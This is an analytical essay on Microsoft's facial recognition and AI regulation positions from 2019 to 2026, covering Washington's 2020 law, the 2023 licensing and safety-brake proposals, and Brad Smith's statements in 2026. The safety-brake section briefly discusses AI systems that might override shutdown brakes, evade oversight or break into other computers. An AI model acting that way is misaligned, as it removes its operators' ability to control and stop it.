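The proposals had their first big test in Microsoft's home state, where the company helped draft the Washington Privacy Act in 2019, according to Wired's *Microsoft Looms Over the Privacy Debate in Its Home State* (2020). The bill, which included rules on facial recognition, passed the state Senate 46 to 1 but failed in the House. Wired reported that Microsoft opposed the House version after legislators added a requirement that companies certify, before deployment, that their software worked equally well for all skin tones and genders. Microsoft's *Our support for meaningful privacy protection through the Washington Privacy Act* (2019) instead complained that the House version would have effectively banned many uses of facial recognition, even against an imminent terrorist threat when there was no time to get a court order.

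Microsoft also lobbied against a separate bill, drafted by the ACLU, that would have stopped state and local agencies from using facial recognition until they met certain conditions. One was a report from the state attorney general showing that the technology was equally accurate across skin colors, genders and ages, according to Biometric Update's *Dueling Washington State facial recognition bills spark regulation debate*.

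In 2020 legislators considered two bills, a new Washington Privacy Act covering companies and a bill from Senator Joe Nguyen covering government agencies. Microsoft's *The new Washington Privacy Act raises the bar for privacy* (2020) supported both. Nguyen's bill passed narrowly on 12 March, and Governor Jay Inslee signed it on 31 March. The privacy act failed again, so the new rules did not cover private use of facial recognition.

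The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6280* (2020) requires state and local agencies that want to use facial recognition to first file a public notice of their purpose. An agency must then write an "accountability report" on the software, the data it uses, its rate of false matches and its likely effects on civil liberties. The agency must also take public comments, hold at least three community meetings, and publish the final report 90 days before it starts using the software. Services already under contract when the law took effect on 1 July 2021 are exempt until the contract is renewed or extended.

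If an agency uses the software in decisions about matters such as housing, jobs or health care, a trained person with the power to change those decisions must review them. Vendors must allow independent testing of their software. If the tests show that it performs materially worse for some groups, the vendor has 90 days to develop and carry out a plan to reduce the difference.

The strictest rules are on surveillance. An agency needs a warrant to follow a particular person through public places over time, to identify people in real time, or to track an unidentified person persistently. It can do these things without a warrant in an emergency, or under a court order to find a missing person or identify the dead. Police cannot rely on a match alone for probable cause, and defendants must be told before trial if an agency used the software on them. The law also forbids agencies from targeting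 people because of their religion, politics or race.

Smith welcomed the law the day it was signed. Microsoft's *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition* called it the first law anywhere devoted exclusively to safeguards on the technology. He was pleased that legislators had considered how agencies should use facial recognition instead of arguing only about whether to ban it. He thought the testing rule would help the market work, because buyers need independent tests to choose the more accurate product.

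### The case against the law

The ACLU of Washington wanted a moratorium so that the communities most affected could decide whether agencies should use the technology at all. It had supported two moratorium bills, including one from Representative Debra Entenman, whom Smith thanked in his post for her work on the issue.

The ACLU of Washington also objected that no one has to approve an agency's accountability report and that agencies face no penalty for breaking the law. It thought human review was a poor safeguard, since people tend to defer to a computer's answer. It argued that agencies could still scan whole crowds at stadiums or places of worship "without any restrictions". Governor Inslee had vetoed a task force with eight seats for advocacy groups because the budget did not fund it.

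The complaint about crowds goes too far, because police need a warrant to identify people in real time. But they can search recorded footage for a face without one, as long as they do not go on to track the person. The enforcement objection is stronger, because the law that Smith welcomed has no penalties. In 2019 Microsoft had written that "any law is only as strong as its enforcement" when it praised the privacy bill's penalties of up to $7,500 per violation.

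Nguyen also drew criticism for working as a program manager at Microsoft while serving as a part-time legislator. Despite its title, OneZero's *A Microsoft Employee Literally Wrote Washington’s Facial Recognition Law* offers evidence only that Nguyen sponsored the bill and that Microsoft supported it. He told Wired that he needed the job because he had three children and a mortgage, and that he was putting "more regulation and oversight" on the industry. Nine other senators sponsored the bill with him. Smith mentioned Nguyen's job in his post but did not discuss the conflict of interest. When the public radio station KUOW asked about Microsoft's part in drafting the state's privacy bill, Smith said that the company was one of many that had offered ideas.

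Microsoft mainly answered demands for stricter rules by arguing that people needed some protection right away. The company argued in its 2019 post on the failed privacy act that legislators should set minimum protections and strengthen them over time. Smith likewise called the 2020 law "the end of the beginning". He did not say why a temporary moratorium could not also protect people while legislators worked on the details.

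Jameson Spivack, who studied facial recognition at Georgetown University, thought companies were supporting mild rules to head off bans. Quartz reported that legislators in California, Maryland, Idaho and South Dakota had taken up bills with nearly identical wording on human review, and that Microsoft had again lobbied on them.

The law's contents only partly support this view. Its warrant rule is stricter than Smith's December 2018 proposal, which covered only ongoing surveillance of specified people. Microsoft supported the bill even though police chiefs called the warrant requirement unnecessary and Motorola, which sells facial recognition cameras, called it too onerous. However, the ACLU reported that the version Microsoft first backed was weaker and that House members had pushed for improvements. The finished law does not restrict whom a company can sell to, and vendors' main obligations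 are to allow testing and fix biased performance. Microsoft seems to have wanted real limits on how police use facial recognition, but in both years it fought proposals that would have kept the product off the market, even temporarily.

### Sales to police and Microsoft's later limits

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the facial recognition business and Amazon paused sales to police for a year. On 11 June, Smith announced that Microsoft would not sell the technology to US police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights" (O'Brien, 2020, *Microsoft joins Amazon, IBM in pausing face scans for police*).

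The decision had little immediate effect on Microsoft's business because the company was not selling the technology to any US police departments. O'Brien wrote that less well-known companies such as NEC and Idemia dominated government contracts. This supported Smith's 2018 argument that one company's refusal would not stop agencies from buying. But the decision also set a limit on government, which Smith had argued in 2018 that companies should not be the ones to do. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020), the company would not publish the criteria its internal committee used to decide on other sales.

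Microsoft (2022) introduced further limits on 21 June 2022, when it published its Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules for building AI. From that day, new customers had to apply for access to facial recognition and describe their intended use, and existing customers had a year to get approval. Microsoft also withdrew general access to features meant to infer a person's emotions, gender or age from their face. It explained that experts did not agree on how to define emotions and that the link between expressions and feelings varied across situations and populations. It kept the features for some accessibility tools, including Seeing AI, its app for people with disabilities.

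An April 2026 copy of Microsoft's documentation still included the approval requirement. In the Revised Code of Washington, *Use for surveillance, real-time identification, or persistent tracking* still had the 2020 wording on warrants in 2026.

Microsoft's access policy still banned police use in July 2025, and Congress had not passed the national law that Smith was waiting for. The company's AI code of conduct in force that month applies the ban to state and local police departments. The ban does not mention federal agencies, including ICE, whose contract had started the dispute in 2018. The code separately forbids all customers from tracking or identifying people in real time without their consent.

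## AI policy on the blog from 2023 to 2026

When Smith proposed rules for facial recognition in 2018, he left open how governments should regulate the rest of AI. He gave a much fuller answer on 25 May 2023 in a post titled "How do we best govern AI?". By then Microsoft was selling access to GPT-4, a model made by its partner OpenAI, and had built the supercomputer in Iowa on which OpenAI developed its models. The post was also the foreword to a longer paper, in which Smith (2023), in *Governing AI*, made five proposals:

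1. Build on existing government safety frameworks, especially the AI Risk Management Framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published in January.
2. Require safety brakes in AI systems that control critical infrastructure.
3. Write laws that match the technology, with different duties for companies that offer applications, develop models and run data centers.
4. Make AI more transparent, and give academics and nonprofit groups access to it.
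5. Form partnerships between companies and governments to deal with the problems AI causes.

The framework in the first proposal gives organizations a method for finding and managing AI risks. Microsoft promised to apply it to all its AI services and to have experts from outside the product team try to make each high-risk system fail before release. Smith wanted an executive order covering companies that sell the US government AI for decisions about people's rights or access to services. These companies would have to declare that they were following the framework, without anyone else checking.

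Under the fourth proposal, Microsoft would publish a yearly report on how it managed AI. It supported a public registry of high-risk systems and labels on AI-generated video and audio that might deceive the public. It also backed a national pool of computing power for academics, who could not afford to study the largest models on their own.

The fifth proposal was the vaguest. As examples, Smith cited the Christchurch Call, an agreement to keep terrorists from broadcasting attacks online, and technology companies' help for Ukraine against Russian hackers.

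### The safety brake

Smith uses the term "safety brake" for a required way to slow or stop an AI system that controls critical infrastructure, such as a power grid or a city's traffic lights. He took the idea from elevators. In 1854 the inventor Elisha Otis cut the cable holding up his elevator in front of a crowd in New York, and a brake caught the car. Building codes later required such brakes.

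The government would first decide which AI systems needed a brake. Smith suggested starting with those that act on large networks, control physical equipment, work at least partly on their own and could do large-scale harm if they failed. A chatbot that answers a power company's customers would be exempt. Developers would have to design each covered system so that it could detect unintended behavior and be shut off. The companies using it would test it regularly and show that people could still control it.

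These systems could run only in licensed data centers, whose operators would have a separate brake in case the one in the software failed.

The paper raised the objection that a sufficiently capable AI system might override the brake, or predict what its operators would do and work around them. Smith replied that outside experts had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for the ability to evade human oversight and found neither capable enough. Those tests covered the models of early 2023, and the paper accepted that testing would have to continue. By October 2026 Smith was talking about AI agents that "break loose" and get into other organizations' computers. The brake in the data center is a better answer to the objection because it does not depend on the AI system's own software, though an AI system good at hacking might attack the data center as well.

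### Licenses for models and data centers

The third proposal, which would have changed the industry most, called for new law for the most powerful models and a new agency to license them. Smith thought existing law could handle most applications of AI, and that regulators mainly needed the staff and expertise to enforce it. Laws against discrimination in mortgage lending, for example, still apply when a bank uses AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked Congress for a licensing system the week before, and Microsoft endorsed the request.

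Smith suggested that regulators initially judge whether a model was powerful enough to need a license by the amount of computing used to train it. He admitted that this was an imperfect guide to what a model can do, and that it would get worse as developers learned to train models more efficiently. He therefore wanted regulators to replace it quickly with a threshold based on dangerous or unprecedented abilities.

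A developer applying for a license might have to notify the agency before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous capabilities, and have its own staff and outsiders test it before release. Monitoring would continue afterward.

The plan included data centers to make the rules easier to enforce. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and the paper called it "trivial" to move them across borders. A data center, which is a building full of specialized chips, is much easier to regulate. Its operator would need a license too, and would have to meet standards for digital and physical security. The operator might also have to report any customer using enough computing power to train a powerful model.

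Smith borrowed part of this from banks, which must verify their customers' identities to prevent money laundering. Under his version, which he called KY3C, companies would know the customers using powerful AI for sensitive purposes, developers would know the cloud their models ran on, and the public would know which content AI had made.

### The Senate testimony

On 12 September 2023 Smith testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. The senators had proposed a framework for AI legislation, with an independent body to license developers. In his written testimony, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, Smith (2023) called the framework "a strong and positive step" and supported licensing for frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. He argued that the risks were too great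 for companies to manage through self-regulation alone.

KUOW reported that Smith compared AI licensing to aircraft certification, telling senators that Boeing cannot sell a new plane to an airline until federal regulators certify it. According to Quartz, he called licensing "indispensable" in high-risk cases but said it would not solve every problem.

In his testimony, Smith also asked for measures that would have helped Microsoft sell AI. He wanted the United States and its allies to recognize one another's safety evaluations, as countries do for aircraft, so that a system approved in one country could qualify in another. Microsoft sells software to governments, and he also urged the senators to give more attention in their framework to the government's own use of AI.

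Hawley objected that Microsoft let 13-year-olds use its chatbot and told Smith, "I don't want 13-year-olds to be your guinea pig."

Blumenthal hoped to pass a law by the end of 2023. Congress did not pass one, and the United States still had no licensing law for AI models in the summer of 2026.

### Whether licensing would protect large companies

Licensing systems tend to favor large companies, which have more money and lawyers to handle the cost of compliance. Microsoft's plan is especially open to this objection because the company ran data centers, sold access to OpenAI's models and built applications on them, so it would have held or depended on licenses at several levels. Smith also offered Microsoft's help in deciding which models would need a license and what applicants would have to do.

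Smith anticipated some of this. The paper said that licensing should cover only a small number of very advanced models. It also said that power companies and model developers, not just giant cloud companies like Microsoft, could build and license their own data centers, and that developers who preferred to rent would have several suppliers.

This is a good answer for most startups, which build products on other companies' models and would not need a license. It is a weaker answer for a startup that wants to compete with OpenAI at the frontier, because it would have to pay for testing and paperwork before its model earned anything.

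Developers of powerful open models could hardly comply with a rule that confined those models to licensed data centers. They publish the weights for anyone to download and run, so they cannot know every cloud on which a model is running. In his testimony, Smith listed the effect on open-source models among the "critical consequences" that Congress would have to consider, but he did not propose a solution.

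Microsoft later put more emphasis on competition. In February 2024 Smith published "AI Access Principles", which he presented as commitments to promote competition. On 1 November 2024 he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, published "AI for Startups" with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in young technology companies. The four defended open-source models and wrote that AI laws should focus on people who misuse the technology and avoid creating new barriers for new businesses.

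The 2024 post answered the objection mostly by moving away from the policy that had prompted it. A license is a barrier by design, because the developer must satisfy a regulator before anyone can misuse the model. Licensing is compatible with punishing misuse, since a government could license a few frontier models and punish misuse of the rest. But a reader of the 2024 post alone would not have guessed that Smith had asked for a licensing agency 18 months earlier.

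### How the subjects of Smith's posts changed

The titles of Smith's posts show roughly how much his focus shifted to AI. Only one of the 12 posts he published between 31 March 2020 and 23 February 2021 was about AI, and it welcomed Washington State's facial recognition law. The others covered topics such as rural broadband, water use, immigration, the presidential election and the SolarWinds attack.

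Smith published 12 posts between September 2023 and July 2024, eight of which have "AI" in the title. Several of these are about controlling the technology. Three concern deepfakes and other abusive content, and one is about AI governance in Japan.

Between September 2025 and July 2026, Smith published 13 posts, alone or with colleagues, and ten have "AI" in the title. Most of the ten are about investment, data centers, skills and adoption. They announce a $30 billion investment in Britain, a $19 billion one in Canada and a data center in Wisconsin that Microsoft calls the most powerful in the world. The latest, by Smith and Nakagawa, Microsoft's chief sustainability officer, is "Responsibly building the AI future". None of the ten titles mentions safety brakes, licenses or legislation. The other three posts are about an investment in the United Arab Emirates, a British competition inquiry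 into cloud computing, and the review of the Israeli military's use of Azure.

A title is weak evidence of what a post argues, since a post about a data center can also ask for a change in the law. The lists also leave out posts by Smith's colleagues, such as one on responsible AI in September 2026 by Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. Still, the change between the second and third lists is large enough to suggest that Smith went from writing often about how to control AI to writing mostly about how to build it and get people to use it.

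In May 2025, Smith testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on competition with China. He argued that the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted. He asked for faster permits for power lines, more training for electricians and other skilled workers, and export rules that would let American companies sell AI to friendly countries.

Smith had already made the argument about adoption in 2023, when he twice told the story of the printing press. It was invented in Germany, but the Dutch and English gained more from it because they took up printed books so eagerly. The story was then a short passage in a case for regulation, but by 2025 adoption had become his main point.

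Building so many data centers also brought Microsoft opposition from many towns. In "Building Community-First AI Infrastructure", published on 13 January 2026, Smith responded to complaints about how much power and water data centers use. He promised that Microsoft would ask utilities to charge it enough to keep its data centers from raising residents' electricity bills. It would also replenish more water than it used, seek no property tax cuts from towns, and provide local jobs and training. These promises are more concrete than most of the company's earlier ones about AI, and residents can check some of them against their electricity bills. Microsoft also needed to make them to get permission to build.

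On 17 February, Smith and Crampton published "We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide", about the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries. Microsoft announced a $50 billion investment in the Global South the same week. Smith said even this was "not nearly enough", according to Hersey (2026), in *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*. He had a fair point about inequality, since countries that cannot afford data centers may miss much of what AI offers. Closing the gap would also give Microsoft many new customers. A post in May made a similar point about uneven adoption within the United States.

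In June, Smith addressed employment in "AI, jobs, and the next generation". That October, he told an AI summit in Dublin that AI's effect on the jobs market might take 25 years to play out, according to The Irish Times' *AI’s impact on jobs market may take 25 years to play out* (2026).

### Smith's three positions on regulation in 2026

Smith continued to discuss regulation, but in 2026 he made some of his most important statements on it in speeches and interviews. Those statements varied a good deal over the year.

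In February, at a summit in India, Smith said that AI companies did not need a law to make them act responsibly on matters like child safety and AI's effect on jobs. He said they already knew what was right, while governments were still debating legislation. As Hersey reported it, Smith was describing what companies can do in the meantime and did not rule out a law. But in 2023 Smith had written that society should not depend on companies' "good judgment and self-restraint alone". He had also argued for regulating facial recognition because responsible companies could lose business to careless ones. The same danger exists with chatbots for children, the subject on which Hawley had challenged him.

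By July he was complaining about the lack of rules. In June the Commerce Department had used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a cybersecurity risk. Officials then pressed OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners. An executive order that month had set up a voluntary review of new models and expressly avoided a licensing system. Critics thought the government was running one anyway, without publishing its criteria.

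Smith agreed with much of this criticism. He told Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*, that the United States had "regulation without transparent or complete rules". He thought the government had been right to act on the risk but had used export controls because it had no better tool. He also said that frontier models need assessment before release.

Microsoft had a commercial reason to want clearer rules. Politicians in Europe and Canada had taken the Anthropic case as a warning about relying on American technology. Smith said they had misread it, since the government had wanted the model off the market in the United States as well as abroad. But he accepted that foreign customers would not buy American services unless they could count on keeping them. A published standard would help with that, though it would not stop a government from ordering a dangerous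 model off the market.

In October he went further. "Right now, your washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI," he told the BBC, in an interview reported by Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*. He made the same point about cartons of milk, a comparison he had already used in Euronews' *Microsoft President on how AI is going to change life* (2024). Voluntary pledges were a good step, he said, but no longer enough. He wanted three things:

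- A safety brake for any AI system that controls critical infrastructure or autonomous devices. Both the company running the model and the cloud it runs on would have one.
- A legal duty to report incidents, so that if an AI agent breaks into an organization's computers, the victim finds out.
- A decision on whether government evaluators should have to approve frontier models before release. Smith called this the biggest and most important of the three.

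Two days after the BBC released the interview, Smith told reporters in Dublin that companies and governments must "act with urgency" on safety standards, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026). Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently been involved in security incidents during testing, and pressure for regulation was growing. Leong (2026) reported in *Microsoft Pres Says Milk Is More Regulated Than AI* that Nadella also called for an emergency brake.

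Much of this came from the 2023 plan. The safety brake from that plan now applies more widely, and approval before release would serve much the same purpose as a license. The duty to tell victims is new. It is also the easiest to justify, because companies already have to report data breaches and hacking victims need to know they were hacked to repair their systems.

Smith was more cautious about government approval before release than he had been in 2023, when he supported a licensing agency outright. He now described approval as a question to settle, though his comparisons with milk and passenger aircraft left little doubt that he still favored it.

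He wanted Britain to lead on global rules because he considered its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, the best in the world. He also thought the US government would listen to Britain more readily than to the EU. Relying on the institute addresses a practical weakness of the 2023 plan, which would have needed a new agency with expertise that few governments had. It leaves open who would enforce a British evaluator's decision about an American model.

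The October proposals would again suit Microsoft in some ways. A brake in the cloud would give large cloud companies an official part in AI safety, and government approval would reassure customers who buy other developers' models through Microsoft. The proposals would also burden the company, since it develops its own models. Microsoft AI, the division that develops them, had published a code of conduct in September, but it is separate from Smith's policy staff.
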